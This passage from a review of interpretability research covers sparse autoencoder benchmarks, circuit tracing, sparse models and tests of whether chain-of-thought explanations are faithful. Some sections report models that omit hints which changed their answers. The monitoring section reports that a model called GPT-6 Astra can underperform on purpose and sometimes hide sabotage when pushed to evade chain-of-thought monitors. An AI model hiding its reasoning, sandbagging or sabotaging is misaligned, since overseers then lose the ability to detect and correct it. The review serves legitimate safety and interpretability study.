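The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest challenge because it nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability and slightly beat it on causal editing. But its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can combine 0.8 parts of the old direction with 0.6 parts of a new one, so it can learn to have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. That is roughly 30 times the similarity that two random directions typically have in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, which is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues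 also raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts the new part to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.681, so this freedom to learn doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Evidence from other tests

A later result strengthens the case against the benchmarks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary of features directly from the weights that turn a model's final activations into word scores, without further training or any text. The dictionary keeps 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy on sparse probing. The model learned those weights, so the dictionary isn't random, but a trained SAE apparently adds little on this measure.

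In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmarks repeatedly on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single runs of sparse probing with one feature have to differ by about 0.035 before noise becomes an unlikely explanation, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 is only 0.03. A benchmark this noisy can't establish whether a trained SAE is better than a handicapped one or only equally good. Chanin also found that two other popular measures got worse as an SAE trained for longer.

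Other tests do distinguish learned features from random ones. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), SAEs with a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones at controlling how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses a slower method to search for known features. The search's initial agreement with the true features was 0.87 when it started from a TopK SAE's directions and 0.30 when it started from random ones. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), SAE features were at least much more specific than random directions and single neurons, which were active on almost any text. On passages written for a different feature's name, random directions and single neurons still scored 36% to 66%, while SAE features scored 2% to 4%.

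### Whether a second run finds the same features

If two SAEs trained on the same model find different sets of features, at most one set can be a list of the model's true parts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites an earlier finding that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For each feature, they picked a partner in the reference SAE twice, once based on the encoder and once based on the decoder. In the table, "same partner" means both methods picked the same one. A strict match also requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

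| Training tokens | ReLU SAE: same partner | ReLU SAE: strict match | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and sparse probing hardly depended on the amount of data. Two SAEs can therefore score equally well on the benchmarks while most of their features differ. Having the same partner is a weak form of agreement. In one pair with medium similarity, the first SAE's feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

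These figures may even overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both lists of thousands of features. That is unlikely to be chance, so the runs probably began from the same random numbers, and part of the agreement may come from that shared start.

The instability may matter less for groups of features than for individual ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the features that changed between runs carried little information and lay in small regions of activation space that recurred from run to run. Different runs might therefore divide the same region into different features. An auditor could still rely on the region, but not on a claim that the model has exactly one feature for "deception".

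### Shapley scores for features

A feature can be active without affecting the output. Removing each feature in turn would show which ones affect it, but this requires a separate run of the model for every feature, so researchers would like a score that takes less compute. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether Shapley values can provide one. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the feature values, and calculated Shapley values for the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

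The size of the Shapley values correlated with the size of these effects at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. For direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was statistically significant. Shapley values, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much better with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them describes the model accurately.

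However, the Shapley values explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose its next word, so Shapley values that are perfectly faithful to the probe could still fail the intervention test.

The averaged scores couldn't have predicted the direction of the effects, because their signs were mostly sampling noise. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in a background sample of other sentences from the same dataset. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.48 in the scored sentences. Its score is −0.04 if its background mean is 0.50, but +0.02 if its background mean happens to be 0.47. The probe's weights don't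 have this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Shapley values for individual sentences did a little better than the averages but were still weak, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

### Editing features

The best evidence for SAE features comes from changing them. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A badly named or meaningless feature would be very unlikely to have that effect. But such a value never occurs in normal use, so the experiment shows that the feature can control the model's output but doesn't measure how much it contributes to an ordinary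 answer. These SAEs also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Smaller, more realistic edits are harder to measure than they seem. A feature may be active on a hundred different words, and researchers usually remove it at the one where it is most active. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point with slightly different settings, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. A feature and its counterpart in another SAE were most active on the same word in only 13.9% of cases. In the standard comparison, 7.6% of the variation in measured effects came from apparent differences between SAEs in how much particular features mattered. This fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same words. Noël withdrew an earlier version's conclusion that a feature's causal importance isn't really a property of the feature.

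*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in AxBench, a 2025 comparison, SAEs were not competitive with prompting, fine-tuning or other simple methods at steering a model. *Methodological disaster zone*, a web page hosted at Stanford, mentions a reply that claims SAEs can beat simple baselines. Prompting doesn't reveal which internal variables the model used, even if it steers the model better, so AxBench is stronger evidence about how useful SAEs are for control than for explanation.

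### Tracing a path from prompt to answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding how one active feature leads to the next, which a list of features doesn't show. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. They then swapped these in for the original layers to build a replacement model made largely of readable features. In this model, they can calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draw the result as a graph.

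"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer without using Texas as a step, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as the graph implied. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible set of feature names, because the prediction could have failed.

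The method leaves a lot unexplained. On its own, the best replacement for a smaller research model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. To explain the model's response to a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for the transcoders' errors. These make the total exact by definition, like the residual in models with a built-in concept layer. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

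### Training with almost no connections

All these methods try to untangle networks that were not trained to be simple. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights, about one in a thousand in the most extreme models. Each unit can then influence only a few others, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many units. This constraint forces the model to learn simple connections without anyone specifying what they should mean.

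The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They replaced the output of every unit outside that part with the unit's average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text about as accurately.

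The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model uses it to predict the closing mark. These units are part of the model itself, so the explanation doesn't depend on a separate SAE that might have found the wrong features.

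Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. In a long list, the same brackets have less effect on the average, so the model should underestimate the depth. When the researchers tested this, long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they could only partly explain the circuits for harder tasks. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain the models people already use, which are usually the ones they want to understand. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing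 one, with connections that translate activations between the two at each layer. Editing a readable unit in the sparse model could then change the ordinary model in the expected way, but they describe these results as preliminary.

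## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

Finding features and circuits takes a lot of work and access to a network's internals. Asking a language model for its reasons is easier. The resulting text, called a self-explanation, comes in two forms, which Sun treats as separate kinds of explanation. The model can explain an answer after giving it, as when a user asks why it called a review negative, but those reasons come too late to have affected the answer. It can also write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain can influence the answer but isn't guaranteed to. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often keep this "thinking" separate from the answer the user sees.

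### Why the reasons sound good

Neither form needs explanation annotations for the task. A lender can ask a model why it rejected an application even if nobody has collected sample reasons for rejections. But the model has still learned from human explanations, because its training text contains many of them. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Like annotators, people who compare two explanations can judge which is more sensible, but not which is more faithful.

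In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues conclude that such training leads to very convincing explanations with no regard for faithfulness. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't fix this, because it rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer, not for describing how the model got there. Madsen and colleagues see one advantage of self-explanation over outside methods. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on everything that determined its answer.

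### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this in 2023. It is a cousin of the planted shortcuts in film reviews:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, the tester assumes that the hint caused the change.
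4. The tester checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin's team found that such cues systematically changed models' answers while the chains of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed chain isn't necessarily a more complete one. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

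Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. The table shows how often two automatic judges found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
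|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two judges applied different standards. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, even if the chain later dismissed his opinion, while Claude judged whether the chain relied on the hint. By Claude's standard, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A single percentage from such a test therefore means little unless the reader also knows how the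 hints were worded and what standard the judge applied.

Young also ran each question only once with each hint. Adding any text can change a close decision, so some answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, an explanation that left out the hint would be correct. This could matter most for the first hint in the table, which accounts for only 650 of the changed answers.

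Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases examined in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the thinking contained keywords from the hint but the visible answer did not. A short answer leaves out most of the thinking anyway, so this gap is weaker evidence of concealment than the title suggests.

If a hint changed the model's answer, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete. An explanation that mentions it could still be wrong about everything else, and the test can't detect causes that nobody planted. The test also works only if hints change the model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect this susceptibility to disappear as models improve, which would leave testers with few changed answers to study.

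### Editing the chain of thought

Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the chain. They cut Claude models' chains short, added mistakes to them or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose a chain reads "3 crates of 12 apples make 36, and selling 6 leaves 30". If the tester cuts it off after "36" and the model still answers 30, the model didn't need to write out the last step. If the tester changes 36 to 38 and the model answers 32, it must have used the number in the text. Rewording checks for a hidden code, like the full stop that stood for a good beer review, because a code in the exact wording would probably not survive a paraphrase.

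Lanham's team found that the chain's influence varied substantially from task to task. The answer can stay the same for several reasons. The model may have computed 30 before writing anything, in which case the chain didn't affect the answer, although it might still describe the steps the network took internally. Or the model may have corrected the inserted mistake, in which case it did use the chain. A chain with an inserted mistake is also another damaged input.

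A chain of thought can fail by having no effect on the answer or by omitting something that caused it, and either failure can occur without the other. Suppose a hint points to B and the model writes three arguments for B without mentioning the hint. If removing the arguments changes the answer, the chain passes the editing test, but it leaves out why the model argued for B. Models that select words as rationales likewise leave out why they selected those words. Conversely, a chain might mention the hint but have no effect on an answer the model had already chosen.

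Faithful CoT, which Young describes, is designed so that the answer must depend on the written reasoning. A language model translates the question into a program, and ordinary software runs it. The program fully explains the answer, but not how the model came to write the program. The method works only for questions that a program can answer.

### Removing the words a model names

Reasons written after the answer need another test, because there is no chain of thought to edit. The tester can ask the model which words mattered, delete them and submit the shortened text in a new conversation. If the model named "horrendous" and still calls the review negative without it, the explanation looks doubtful. This is the comprehensiveness test applied to the model's own list, and redundant words can distort the result in the same way. The test can't be applied to a reason such as "the tone is sarcastic",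 which doesn't name any words to delete.

A tester can also ask the model to predict what the deletion would do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A". They balanced the cases so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. But when they asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

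### Predicting the answers to related questions

If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, a reader should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne and colleagues turn this into a measure. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer an altered question, once without the explanation and once with it:

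- normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they eliminate a third of its errors, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Each altered question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which largely avoids the problem of damaged inputs. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models.

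Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

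A model's explanation could also help simply because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But the other models' explanations still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't require a model to have special access to its own reasoning.

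The predictor can also be a person. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both human users and language models as predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same comparison to attribution scores turned into sentences, so researchers can use the test to compare self-explanations with other methods.

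A positive gain shows that explanations contain useful information about a model's behaviour, but not that they describe the computation behind it. Randomness in the model's answers can also lower the gain. Qwen3-32B sometimes answers the same question differently, so even a predictor that always predicted its most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some, but not most, of the shortfall. The main results cover only questions with two possible answers, and the average gain on the moral dilemmas was just 6%.

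### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also search chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A chain can leave out many causes of the answer and still be useful for this, as long as it reveals the behaviour the monitor is looking for. This property is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the decrease "substantial".

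When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests on purpose without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in the model's chains of thought, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can leave out but don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

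Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers several times and so do more of their computation before writing a word. The safety experts it quotes worry less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning.

### Training on measured effects

People can't write faithful explanations for a model to learn from, but experiments can supply some of the facts. Li and colleagues intervene on a model, record what happens and train a second model, the explainer, to predict the result. One of their interventions is activation patching:

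1. The target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France".
2. The researchers run it on "Rome is the capital of" and copy the activations for one word, from one group of layers, into the first run.
3. They record whether the answer changes, for example to "Italy".
4. The explainer receives the copied activations and a description of the intervention, and learns to state the result.

The labels are measured outcomes, so no annotator has to judge which explanation is right. A second explainer learned to predict the effect of removing a hint. A third learned to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, but an automated method wrote its labels, which are less certain. The table shows how often explainers for Qwen3-8B predicted the whole result correctly.

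| Explainer | Copied activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own results better than Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict them. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, but the hint results may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can ignore the hint, answer the question itself and usually reach the answer the original would have given. It could then predict the outcome well without using any record of how the hint had influenced the original answer.

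The explainer trained on features also described whole activations, which it had not trained on, better than simpler methods did. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so their results don't show whether learning to answer one kind helps with another.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected more varied labels. In their system, a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's replies, mostly to prompts from real users, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the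 arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Both models improved substantially on new cases, on conversations from a different source and on the hint test, which they had not been trained on. Earlier training of this kind had improved results only on similar tests, such as a new format of hint.

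On the new cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. Giving Claude a sparse autoencoder's features or verbal descriptions of the activations did not improve its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' evidence for privileged access. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict, because a model can work out its own answer to a multiple-choice question more easily than how often a behaviour would appear in 30 open-ended replies.

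Users usually want a reason for an answer, not a yes-or-no prediction about an edit they could test themselves. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models on the investigating model's written explanations. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's didn't improve. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The measurements behind the yes-or-no labels were sound, but the investigating model had to interpret them to write its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues think many of those explanations were partly wrong or missed important causes.
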